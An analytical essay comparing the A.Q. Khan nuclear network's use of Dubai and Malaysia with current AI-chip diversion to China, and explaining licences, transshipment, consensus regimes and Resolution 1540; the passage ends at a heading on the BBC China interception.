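# Transshipment hubs and uneven national enforcement: the Khan nuclear network and the diversion of AI chips

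## Export controls and the countries goods pass through

Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without the government's permission. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means to make them, away from buyers they distrust. Many controlled goods are dual-use, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, the text of a proposed European Union regulation, defines as having both civil and military uses.

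A government can enforce its export controls at its own border. Once goods leave, they can pass through several other countries, sometimes three or four, whose governments differ greatly in what they forbid and how closely they check. These differences are central to two cases. The network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan moved parts for uranium centrifuges through Dubai and Malaysia in the years up to 2003. AI chips subject to US export controls are still reaching China through Singapore, Malaysia and other countries.

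### What a licence does, and what officials can see

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient for a stated use. The exporter, usually the seller, applies to the government of the country the goods are leaving. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, handles licences for chips and most other dual-use goods.

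Most exports do not go through this procedure. US regulations cover all US-origin goods anywhere in the world, but according to BIS, an exporter needs a licence only when a specific rule requires one, depending on the item, country, recipient and use. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution involving shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Prosecutors said that neither destination required a licence at the time. Based on those stated destinations, nobody had to apply for a licence, and no licensing officer had to consider the buyer.

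An exporter who applies for a license must identify all the parties at the receiving end on the form. BIS distinguishes the purchaser, who makes the deal, from the intermediate consignee, an agent such as a forwarding company that takes possession of the goods to deliver them. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the goods for itself. The end user is the person or organization that finally uses them, and may also be the ultimate consignee. A licensing officer cares most about the end user, whom a diverter has the most reason to disguise.

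Smugglers usually use a front company, a firm that poses as the buyer or user to hide the real one. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in a Tampa case allege that Janford Realtor acted as the buyer of graphics processors bound for China, and that it had never completed a property deal. An order that does not fit the buyer's business is one of the warning signs listed in a BIS (2012) booklet for exporters, which gives the example of a small bakery that wants sophisticated computers.

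Once goods have left, the exporting government has little information about them beyond the export declaration and any license application. It does not automatically learn that the buyer has resold them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged BIS to require a notice whenever a controlled AI chip crosses another border or changes owner. It also urged chip designers to add software that would let owners prove a chip is not in China. BIS would have little need for either measure if it already had this information.

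BIS has a small number of officers abroad. The law firm Miller Canfield says their main task is targeted end-use checks, in which they work with the host government to verify that goods in their region are being used lawfully. Each check covers one site on one day, and people can prepare for it. According to a US indictment summarised by EconoTimes, a recording from December 2025 shows a broker and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers on equipment the evening before a Commerce Department inspection.

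Customs officers in the country where the goods have landed, by contrast, can open the crate. But they often don't know what the buyer promised a foreign government, and their own law may give them no reason to ask.

### One shipment, four words

Writers often use "transit", "transshipment", "re-export" and "diversion" loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. A hypothetical shipment helps distinguish them. A company in Ohio sells forty vacuum pumps to a food-packing plant in Nairobi, and the pumps travel through Dubai.

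The pumps are in *transit* if they stay on board while the ship calls at Dubai. They pass through the United Arab Emirates without clearing customs there and continue to Kenya on the same voyage.

Suppose instead that dockers unload the crate into a bonded warehouse, and a week later another carrier takes it to Mombasa under new paperwork. This is called *transshipment*. The crate has still not cleared customs in Dubai, and US rules still treat the transaction as an export from the United States to Kenya. In a similar example from BIS, goods bound for France that change ships in Britain count as an export to France.

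Now suppose a dealer in Dubai buys the pumps, clears them through customs and puts them into stock, and the Nairobi plant orders all forty in the spring. The pumps have made two separate trips between two pairs of parties. The trip from Dubai to Kenya is a *re-export*, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as the shipment of an item under US rules from one foreign country to another. BIS advises that the dealer may need a US licence for it, even though neither the dealer nor the customer is in the United States. The sale is ordinary business if the dealer has that licence or no rule requires one.

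*Diversion* means that the pumps go to a user or country other than the one the exporter declared or the government permitted. For example, a forwarder in Dubai might send the crate to a missile factory in another country while the file in Ohio still lists a food-packing plant. The term applies whatever route the pumps take. Diversion can happen from the free-zone warehouse, from the dealer's shelves, or in Nairobi a year later, if the packing plant sells the pumps to a neighbour who plans to use them for something else.

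Much of the literature defines transshipment less strictly. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020), a study of smuggling for weapons programmes, uses the term whenever a good goes from A to B and then to C, even if the supplier believes that B is the last stop. The stricter definition is worth keeping because it distinguishes cases by what the exporting government had a chance to refuse. When goods only change ships in Dubai on their way to Kenya, the original papers name Kenya, and an official in Washington can object to that destination. When a dealer in Dubai buys them for stock, the papers name no destination beyond Dubai.

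### Why hubs attract trade

A transshipment hub is a country or port that handles a large volume of goods bound for other places. Goods pass through hubs partly because large ships are cheapest to run between a few large ports, from which smaller vessels carry cargo onward. A trader with stock in Dubai or Singapore can also supply a whole region in days. Many hubs have free zones, where firms can land, store, repack and send on goods with few formalities and no import duty. Many trading houses, banks and freight forwarders, which arrange transport for other companies, set up around the port.

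Transshipment hubs compete largely on speed, and opening containers for inspection slows them down. Customs services also have little stake in goods that are only passing through, since no duty is due on them and they won't be sold locally. The law often reflects this. According to the Export Control Organisation's *Guidance on transit and transhipment*, Britain let goods on its military and dual-use lists cross the country without a British licence if they had a fixed destination outside it and the exporter met certain conditions, though the exemption excluded a range of sensitive goods and destinations. Austria similarly requires no authorisation by default for dual-use goods in transit, but its Ministry of Economy, Energy and Tourism may demand one in individual cases.

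These conditions also help diverters. Repacking is normal in a free zone, so a new label doesn't attract attention, and a trading company with two employees and no website looks like hundreds of honest ones. Diverters also have many forwarders to try. One firm told BIS that buyers turned away by one branch of a company will try its other branches, and will go from forwarder to forwarder until they find one that asks few questions. Albright and colleagues conclude that front companies, forwarders and free zones together can make some routes nearly impossible to trace to the end.

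Governments have long known about these problems. BIS was already running an initiative against diversion through the major hubs when it drafted its first advice to exporters on the subject, in 2003. Its later booklet lists obstacles that include the difficulty of searching and seizing cargo without slowing legitimate shipments, which are the majority, and the "misperception" that such controls are bad for business. That perception is partly right. A well-run system may attract careful companies, but a port that holds up containers is at a disadvantage when its neighbour lets them through, and the benefit of its controls goes largely to other countries.

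The best-known attempt to measure how widely governments' trade controls differ is the Peddling Peril Index, in which the institute behind *Illicit Trade Networks* scores 200 countries and territories. Albright and colleagues report that in the 2019/2020 edition, 150 of the 200 earned less than half of the available points, and some 120 had no export controls in any general sense. Scores for the ability to monitor trade and detect trafficking ranged from about 10 percent of the possible points to 76 percent. The institute chose the weights itself, and the index scores laws and databases rather than how many shipments are inspected. Still, no plausible reweighting would eliminate the differences between countries.

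### Centrifuge parts and AI accelerators

A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form very fast to separate its lighter atoms from its heavier ones. The lighter atoms sustain a chain reaction, and they make up less than one percent of natural uranium. Moderate enrichment produces fuel for most power stations, and much further enrichment, on the same sort of machine, produces the material for a bomb. A plant needs thousands of centrifuges, along with pumps, valves, gauges, power supplies and special metals. Some components have hardly any other use, but many are everyday industrial goods or close relatives of them. Two of the products whose illicit purchase Albright and colleagues trace in detail are pressure transducers, which measure gas pressure in all sorts of factories, and high-strength carbon fibre, which is also used in aircraft. A customs officer who finds such a product in a crate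 needs to know who ordered it to judge what it is for, because many legitimate firms might order the same thing.

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The United States has widened its export controls on these chips step by step since October 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The official reason, given in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, also sees the controls as part of an economic contest. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, under strict conditions, for applications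 to export some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

Most of these chips are shipped in servers. Nvidia and its rivals supply server builders, who mount several accelerators in each machine and sell the machines to data-centre operators, either directly or through distributors and resellers. Each sale puts another company between the chip designer and the end user. CNAS considers two smuggling routes most likely. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud-computing business as a front, order large volumes directly from a server builder or chip maker, and send part of the order on to China. The servers are valuable for their size. One reported order, for servers containing 2,400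 H100s, came to $120 million, or about $50,000 a chip.

Unlike centrifuge parts, an AI accelerator can be used from another country. A customer in China can rent one in Malaysia over the internet, and no customs service would notice because the hardware does not cross a border.

### The two cases and the question

Khan helped build Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold the technology abroad. Its best-known shipment was on the *BBC China*, which left Dubai in 2003 with centrifuge parts for Libya's secret enrichment programme. The ship was German-owned and sailed under the flag of Antigua and Barbuda. Albright and colleagues report that the German government persuaded the owner to send it to Italy, where the cargo was unloaded. No single authority was in charge of the whole chain. The main supplier states had agreed on common lists of nuclear goods, but each state applied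 the lists itself, and most countries were not part of the arrangement.

The United States claims authority over chips wherever they go, while other governments bring cases under their own laws. Singapore's prosecutors have charged four people and four companies over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The charges they added in July 2026 are for fraud and money laundering (Hsiao, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*, 2026). Taiwan charged nine people in August over AI servers that went to China (CNA, *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case*, 2026). In November BIS imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, and said it would consider penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

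When enforcement is spread over many governments, many officers can lawfully open a warehouse, but there are also many places where nobody will. A single government directing enforcement can close a route for every seller at once, but it has to rely on others to search and arrest on their own territory, and the whole effort depends on its own resolve. That resolve is a current concern. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) noted that the November rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had itself ignored chip smuggling.

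## What consensus regimes leave to each government

When the *BBC China* left Dubai in 2003, the main shared rules on nuclear exports came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an association of countries that supply nuclear materials and equipment. The NSG is a consensus regime. Its members agree on control lists unanimously, and each then applies them under its own law.

The freedom this leaves to each member is usually called *national discretion*. Each government decides whether to grant a licence, how hard to look for illegal shipments and how to punish the people who send them. Neither another member nor the group can overrule it. The same principle holds in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods. According to its *About Us* page, the decision to allow or refuse a transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

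Members of a consensus regime must all agree to put an item on the control list. Each government then has discretion over what it does, or fails to do, about that item. Critics often conflate consensus with this national discretion. Khan's network took advantage of the discretion, while the difficulty with AI accelerators has been reaching consensus to list them.

### What NSG members agree on

Seven governments, among them the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany, began meeting in London in 1975, a year after India set off a nuclear device using technology it had acquired for peaceful purposes. In 1978 they and several others, now known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), published guidelines through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as INFCIRC/254. According to the group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine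 Republic* (2026), the NSG was then inactive until 1991. By that time it was clear that Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), had sought dual-use goods outside the guidelines to build equipment the guidelines covered. In 1992 the members added a second set of guidelines for dual-use goods.

Each set has its own list. The Trigger List, in Part 1, covers equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. The Dual-Use List, in Part 2, covers goods such as machine tools and lasers. Its entries are narrow and technical because members wanted to control only goods that matter to a weapons programme and that officials can realistically track.

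The members have also agreed conditions of supply for goods on the Trigger List. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should approve a transfer only if the receiving government formally promises not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive. A country without nuclear weapons must normally also have accepted IAEA safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting, on all its nuclear material. If the recipient passes the goods on, the next recipient has to make the same promises, and for enrichment equipment the original supplier must also consent. Even with these promises, a supplier should refuse unless it is satisfied that the goods won't contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The members added that principle in 1994, and VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from a Vienna research centre, traces it to the discovery of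 Iraq's secret programme.

These conditions work best when the buyer is a government that admits what it is buying. A smuggler who describes a centrifuge part as a water pump part never has to ask a government for a promise.

The members also warn one another about suspicious buyers. Since 1992, a government that refuses a licence for a dual-use item has notified the other members, which have agreed not to approve the same sale without consulting it first. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, calls this the "no undercut" policy.

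A trading company in Dubai might order a listed machine tool from a firm in Austria. The firm applies for a licence, but Austrian officials distrust the buyer, so they refuse and send out a notice of the refusal. The buyer then tries a firm in Spain. Spanish officials must consult the Austrians first, but they may still approve the sale. If the Spanish firm ships the tool without applying, or under a false description, no licensing officer looks up the notice, and enforcement depends on Spain's customs service and prosecutors.

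### What they leave open

The NSG guidelines are not legally binding. Members commit to applying them through national law, and the group makes no collective decisions on licence applications. The Part 1 guidelines include a single sentence on enforcement, under which suppliers should have licensing rules, enforcement measures and "penalties for violations". It does not specify how many inspections to carry out, and it sets no minimum penalty, so one member can fine an exporter for something that would mean years in prison in another.

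The NSG also has no staff who could check. It has no formal secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website. Each government pays for its own licensing officers, customs laboratories and investigators, and decides how many to have.

Each member government chooses when to apply changes to the lists. According to slides the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented at an NPT conference, a government may apply changes after each annual meeting or wait until the IAEA officially publishes them, every three years. The IAEA published the changes of 2023, 2024 and 2025 together in April 2026. An exporter could therefore have needed a licence for a newly listed item in one member country well before a competitor needed one in another.

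The Zangger Committee, which dates from 1971 and has 39 members, has a narrower scope than the NSG. It interprets one clause of the NPT, Article III.2, which allows parties to supply specially designed nuclear equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. It does not cover dual-use goods, which include most of the pumps, valves and metals in a centrifuge plant.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, has 42 members and a small secretariat in Vienna. Its members report, generally every six months, on certain dual-use exports to non-members that they have refused. In an undated release, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that all 33 countries then in the arrangement had affirmed that enforcement should include prevention, investigation, penalties and international cooperation. The countries left the content of each to national law.

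### Weak members and non-members

Businessmen and workshops in Germany, Switzerland, South Africa and Turkey supplied Khan's network, which was led from Pakistan and moved its goods through the UAE and Malaysia. These countries had very different obligations to the NSG, as the entry dates published by the IAEA show. The table also includes Singapore because of its later role in the chip trade.

| Country | Entry into the NSG | Position at the end of 2003 |
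|---|---|---|
| Germany | January 1978 | Member |
| Switzerland | January 1978 | Member |
| South Africa | March 1995 | Member |
| Turkey | April 2000 | Member |
| Pakistan | None; declared adherence in May 2016 | Outside |
| UAE | None; declared adherence in January 2022 | Outside |
| Malaysia | None | Outside |
| Singapore | None | Outside |

By 2003, Germany and Switzerland had belonged to the NSG for a quarter of a century, so officials there who missed a shipment of listed goods were failing to do what their governments had promised. But the NSG had no dual-use guidelines before 1992. A German firm that sold Pakistan an unlisted machine in the 1980s may have broken German law, but it did not breach any NSG rule. Turkey joined only in 2000, three years before the *BBC China* sailed. A Turkish workshop that exported the same part in 1999 and 2001 would have been in a non-member state the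 first time and a member state the second.

Albright and colleagues conclude from smuggling cases that some NSG members enforce their laws far better than others. That is plausible, but such cases are an awkward basis for ranking countries. A long list of prosecutions can reflect either many smugglers or good investigators, and a country that never investigates will have no cases.

Pakistan, the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore had made no commitments to the NSG. Pakistan had also never joined the NPT. The other three were parties to the treaty and bound by Article III.2, but that clause does not cover dual-use goods, and it leaves each government to work out how to police private companies.

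National enforcement failed in the member states where Khan's network operated (Germany, Switzerland, South Africa and, from 2000, Turkey), and the regime had no way to detect or correct the failure. Consensus was not the problem, since the members had agreed on the lists. The regime did not apply in Dubai and Malaysia, which explains much of what happened there. The claim that consensus regimes failed to stop Khan, which is often made, therefore fits only the members. A stronger criticism is that the regime covered too few countries, 40 at the end of 2003, and had been built around manufacturers when much of the risk lay with traders.

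A single shipment could involve both problems. The NSG guidelines apply to sales to non-members, so German officials were supposed to examine an order from Dubai for listed goods like one from anywhere else. Dubai's weak controls mattered most when that check had failed or when a part came from a workshop in a country outside the regime.

A weak member needs more inspectors and more willing prosecutors, while a non-member may first need an export control law. Countries that can supply only goods in transit may qualify for the NSG, so hubs can in principle join, but a candidate is expected to have an effective legal system of export controls already. A hub without one is therefore a poor candidate, even though the NSG is the group that most needs its help. Such a hub can still declare that it will follow the guidelines, as the UAE and Pakistan later did, but the NSG does not verify these declarations.

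### Catch-all controls

A control list covers only the goods it names, so a buyer can order a valve that falls just short of the listed specification, or the materials and machines to make a listed part domestically. To close this gap, governments use a *catch-all control*, a rule that requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. Some NSG members had such rules in the 1990s, but the group adopted a catch-all mechanism only in 2004, at a meeting in Göteborg, after Khan's network had come to light.

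Governments still differ over how much suspicion is enough to require a licence for unlisted goods. The basic EU rule applies when exporters know of a weapons use or the authorities have told them of one. Luxembourg and Hungary also require a licence when exporters have "grounds for suspecting" that the goods may serve such a use, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

An unlisted valve does not look suspicious, so a catch-all control works only if someone knows about the buyer. The exporter may know, but could lose the sale by saying so. An intelligence service may know, but it is often a foreign one that does not want its source discussed in a licensing office or a courtroom. The government must then be willing to stop one of its own companies from selling an everyday product because of a suspicion it may not be able to explain. As a result, one country might use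 its catch-all clause every week while another with the same clause never uses it.

### Resolution 1540

In September 2003, President George W. Bush urged the UN Security Council to require every country to adopt strict export controls. The United States negotiated a text with the other permanent members. According to *Appendix 11A*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the small number of negotiators caused "some consternation" among other UN members, and the Council held an open meeting six days before the vote so that they could comment.

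The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states, whether or not they belong to a supplier regime. The resolution requires every state to have effective laws controlling the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. Each state must also control the financing and transport of such trade, establish end-user controls, act against illegal brokers, and set and enforce criminal or civil penalties for breaking its export laws. The resolution is best known for its provisions on terrorists and other private parties, but the London institute Chatham House pointed out that the duty to have domestic controls is not limited to them.

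This was a large change for the UAE and Malaysia, and the wording on transit and transshipment applied directly to their ports. But the Council did not define how much control is "appropriate" or "effective", and it called for national control lists only "when necessary".

The resolution also set no penalty for governments that do nothing; its penalties are for traders. The Council created a committee, asked each state to report within six months, and invited richer states to help those that lacked laws or money. It could punish a negligent government, but only by voting again. Some governments, including those of the UAE and Malaysia, later passed export control laws, and in 2016 the Council called for more attention to enforcement and transshipment in a follow-up resolution. But Albright and colleagues found in 2020 that states had not fully implemented the original resolution and that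 information on compliance was irregular.

Since 2004, the UAE and Malaysia have been much closer to the position of an NSG member. They are obliged to control nuclear-related trade but have wide discretion over how to do it.

### The case for national discretion

In describing itself, the NSG defends national licensing as "the prerogative and right of all States". Through licensing, a government decides what its own citizens may sell and backs that decision with criminal law, and few governments would hand that power to foreigners. This is a good explanation of why the regimes leave licensing to each government, but it doesn't show that the regimes work.

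A better argument for leaving export decisions to each government is that more states will join. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. COCOM had 17 members, who could block one another's most sensitive sales. Wassenaar, which gives no member such a veto, started with 33, including Russia. The end of the Cold War explains much of that growth, so the comparison proves little. Still, it is hard to imagine Russia, or India today, joining a body in which the United States could veto its exports.

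National officials also have useful local knowledge. They know their own companies, can visit the factory, and can gather evidence in a form their courts accept. They can be stricter than the group, since the NSG guidelines expressly allow suppliers to add their own conditions.

But an official who knows a company well also knows how many people it employs, and may hesitate to refuse it a license. Local officials usually know the seller, while the deception is usually on the buyer's side, in another country. Smugglers need only one lenient member, and the regimes keep their discussions confidential, which spares that member public embarrassment. Members could address these problems without a common licensing authority. They could agree on minimum penalties, or let outsiders review their customs work, and still decide every application themselves, so the membership argument is weaker against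 these reforms.

### AI accelerators and the need for unanimity

No regime is publicly known to have adopted a list entry written for AI accelerators. An entry would fit most naturally on the Wassenaar dual-use list, which has categories for electronics and computers. A powerful server may exceed one of the list's older general thresholds, but members did not write those with AI training in mind. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) highlights changes concerning lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, among other things, but none concerning AI chips. The next annual meeting is due in December 2026.

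Every Wassenaar decision needs the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block additions to the control list, according to *EU updates dual-use control list* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The European Commission (2025) likewise blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes the export control regimes agreed in 2024. American and European officials have discussed carrying on without Russia, which WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one". But Russia was still listed as a member a year later, and it could presumably use the consensus rule to block its own expulsion.

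Russia is not the only obstacle. The other members, including India, South Africa, Mexico and Turkey, would all have to accept a control aimed largely at China, with which they trade. The NSG would be an even less likely forum because it deals with nuclear trade and China has been a member since May 2004.

Governments that want such controls have therefore adopted them outside the regimes. SIPRI reports that a growing number of states and the EU have controlled items that Russia's veto kept off the Wassenaar list. Britain has a national control aimed at chips that the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025) describes as "most suitable for AI training". Several EU countries, including France, Germany and Finland, have national lists that cover certain emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells. EU law allows other member states to require licences for goods on those lists too,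 as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. The United States has acted under its own rules since 2022.

The EU has also put some advanced computing chips on its common list, The Brussels Times reported in September in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The change took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade software company AEB. Whether it covers a particular accelerator depends on the chip's technical specifications. The update combined regime decisions with extra commitments accepted by member states, and the chips were probably among those extra commitments. When Britain announced similar changes, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) listed advanced computing separately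 from what the regimes had agreed.

This is quicker than waiting for Russia, but it brings back some of the unevenness that common lists were supposed to remove. Hogan Lovells notes that EU countries' national lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A Wassenaar entry would give members a common text, but it would not bind Singapore, Malaysia or the UAE, which are not members.

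## How the Khan network used Dubai and Malaysia

In 1997, Libya asked A.Q. Khan to supply centrifuges for a secret enrichment programme. Over the next six years, his associates ordered parts from companies in Europe, Turkey and Malaysia, and shipped many of them through Dubai to hide that they were going to Libya. The network had some of the parts made in Malaysia, which, like the UAE, was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

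The first detailed public account of the operation was the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). It relies heavily on interviews with B.S.A. Tahir, the Sri Lankan businessman who arranged the shipping, who had good reason to shift some of the blame to others. The police also had a reason to treat the Malaysian factory involved leniently, because it belonged to Scomi Group, in which the prime minister's son had a stake, according to Taipei Times (2008). Invoices and IAEA inspections support much of the police account but contradict parts of it.

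### Tahir's business in Dubai

Tahir took over SMB, his family's company in Dubai, in 1985, and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. He told the police that his work for Khan began in 1994 or 1995, when Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir arranged for an Iranian company's ship to carry the containers from Dubai to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in UAE cash, which came in two briefcases and ended up in the flat where Khan stayed when he visited Dubai.

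By the time of the Libyan order, SMB was selling computers. In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, President Bush (2004) called SMB Computers a front for the network. He described Tahir as the network's finance chief, money launderer and shipping agent, who used the firm as cover for moving centrifuge parts. But SMB was also a working company. Taipei Times (2004) reported that the day after the speech, its headquarters was full of shocked salesmen and technicians, and the receptionist could not keep up with the calls. A real business is better cover than an empty office because a computer dealer ships and receives crates all the time, so a freight forwarder has no reason to question another shipment.

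The named buyer of the Malaysian parts was Gulf Technical Industries (GTI), another Dubai company, rather than SMB. The Malaysian factory told reporters that it had shipped four consignments to GTI, but the police found from the delivery papers that all four had gone to Aryash Trading Company. The police also published a delivery note addressed to GTI for goods that a consultant at the factory had redirected to a third firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The note is dated 1 August 2002, four months before the first of the four consignments. Either there was an earlier delivery that the police did not count, or one of the dates is wrong.

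Dealers in a trading port often sell goods that are still at sea, so changing a shipment's recipient is routine. This also helps diverters, because an investigator who traces the recipient named on the original documents finds a firm that never had the goods.

The network further hid the trail by repackaging parts in Dubai before sending them to Libya. Workshops shipped the finished parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates, which are buyers' signed statements of who will use the goods. This account comes from Dawn's summary of work by the Institute for Science and International Security, David Albright's research group in Washington. Disguising nuclear shipments in Dubai was an old practice. *Nukes 'R' Us* (2004), a New York Times article by Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz, who tracked weapons smuggling for the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, describes an early example. In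 1982 a German exporter sent 70 tons of heavy water, which some reactors need, from China to Dubai. After the labels were changed, 60 tons went to India and 10 to Argentina.

UAE law put few obstacles in the network's way, as the country had not yet passed an export control law. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, judged that before the Security Council acted in 2004, the UAE had "little clear obligation" to check what crossed its borders. Dubai's customs agency more or less advertised this light oversight. Milhollin and Motz quote its promise that traders could move goods through the city "without any hassles". A false description on a manifest may well have been an offence, but detecting it would have required someone to open the container.

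The lack of a law does not explain everything, though. According to the same article, UAE customs officials let 66 American high-speed switches, which can detonate nuclear weapons, go to a businessman in Pakistan in 2003 even though Washington had protested. Milhollin and Motz were arguing for penalties against Dubai and chose their examples accordingly, but this one is hard to explain innocently.

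### Making parts in Malaysia

In *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks* (2018), Daniel Salisbury of King's College London proposes a loose typology of the ways smugglers exploit "third countries", which are neither the original supplier's nor the final user's. The familiar ways are transshipment and re-export. Manufacturing in the third country is rarer, and the main examples come from the Khan network, which used Malaysia this way and also Turkey, where workshops assembled centrifuge motors and electrical equipment from European parts.

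Salisbury argues that a country's level of development and a network's personal connections there often matter as much as weak regulation in attracting the network. Both factors applied to Malaysia, which had modern machine shops and where Tahir had married a Malaysian woman in 1998 and become a permanent resident. According to the police, he first planned to make the parts in Turkey, an NSG member, but changed his mind.

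Figures on Iran's later smuggling, which Salisbury cites from the research group Project Alpha, support the same conclusion. Of 122 cases, 38 involved China and 13 the UAE. Only three involved Malaysia alone, fewer than the United States (six), Austria (five) or Spain (four). Those three countries had much stricter controls than Malaysia for most of the period, but they also had more of what Iran wanted to buy, so strict laws did not keep buyers away.

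The Malaysian factory, in Shah Alam near Kuala Lumpur, had about 30 permanent staff. It belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of a group that served the oil industry. The police described SCOPE as a general engineering firm that made car parts, among other things. But according to Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate n related supply*, the factory opened in 2001 specifically to fill the GTI order, which Tahir had arranged. The contract was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time.

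Tahir sent SCOPE a technical consultant, the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, whose father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. SCOPE bought lathes and machining centres from Britain and France through Tinner's family, and Tinner set them up. Staff recalled that he took back each drawing when a part was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he apparently took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

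SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal company, which had obtained it from suppliers in Europe and Russia. The police stressed that the grades, 6061 and 6082, were not controlled, but their account is incomplete. *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2010), which Albright published to accompany his book *Peddling Peril*, includes a June 2002 invoice for tubes of a stronger alloy, 7075, for the rotors of an older type of centrifuge. These tubes were on the dual-use lists and would usually have needed a licence. A second Malaysian company near SCOPE turned them into rotors.

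One delivery note in the collection illustrates how hard it was to follow a single part. In November 2001, SCOPE's predecessor, a Malaysian company, bought aluminium blanks for motor housings from Bikar in Singapore and had them sent to a firm in Switzerland. The Swiss firm machined them and shipped them to Turkey, where another branch of the network installed the motors. The note lists Urs Tinner as the contact, five months before he became SCOPE's consultant, according to the police.

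SCOPE made 14 types of part and sent them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. None of the parts rotated. They included casings, the outer tubes in which the rotors spin, and molecular pumps, which help keep a vacuum around the rotors. Blackford puts SCOPE's share at about 15 percent of all the components the network meant to supply to Libya.

### What SCOPE knew

SCOPE said Tahir had told it the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Its factory manager told reporters that he could not have said what any of the parts was for, that nobody thought they needed a special export permit, and that they had gone through normal customs procedures. The police accepted this. They asked two Malaysian nuclear agencies to look at photographs of the seized parts, and even those experts found it hard to say that the parts came from a centrifuge. The licensing board wrote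 that, without more of the assembly, the parts could belong to many industrial or household devices.

That supports the workers' story better than the management's. A machinist cutting aluminium rings to a drawing learns very little from it. The managers also knew that they had one large customer, in a trading city, whose representative wiped the computers. On the other hand, oil companies do guard their designs, and Tinner's secrecy makes more sense if he had something to hide from SCOPE, since he would not have needed to take the drawings away from people who already knew what they were. The management quite possibly believed Tahir and did not try very hard to check.

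The police concluded that nobody at SCOPE had broken the law. Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover such parts, and the country had not signed the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. The police chief said Tahir had committed no crime in Malaysia either, according to Fox News' *Confessed nuclear black marketeer freed*.

The police seem to have been right about Malaysian law. They were less convincing when they added that the Additional Protocol would not have covered the parts anyway, because they were "basic components". Blackford points out that the protocol's list of reportable exports clearly covers them. The police also claimed that the NPT has no control over centrifuge components, although Article III.2 covers equipment specially designed for enrichment. Blackford allows that Malaysia could plausibly argue it had broken no commitment,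 since the treaty does not list this equipment. The police ended by noting, correctly, that most of the people in the network were Europeans from NSG countries.

### The interception of the BBC China

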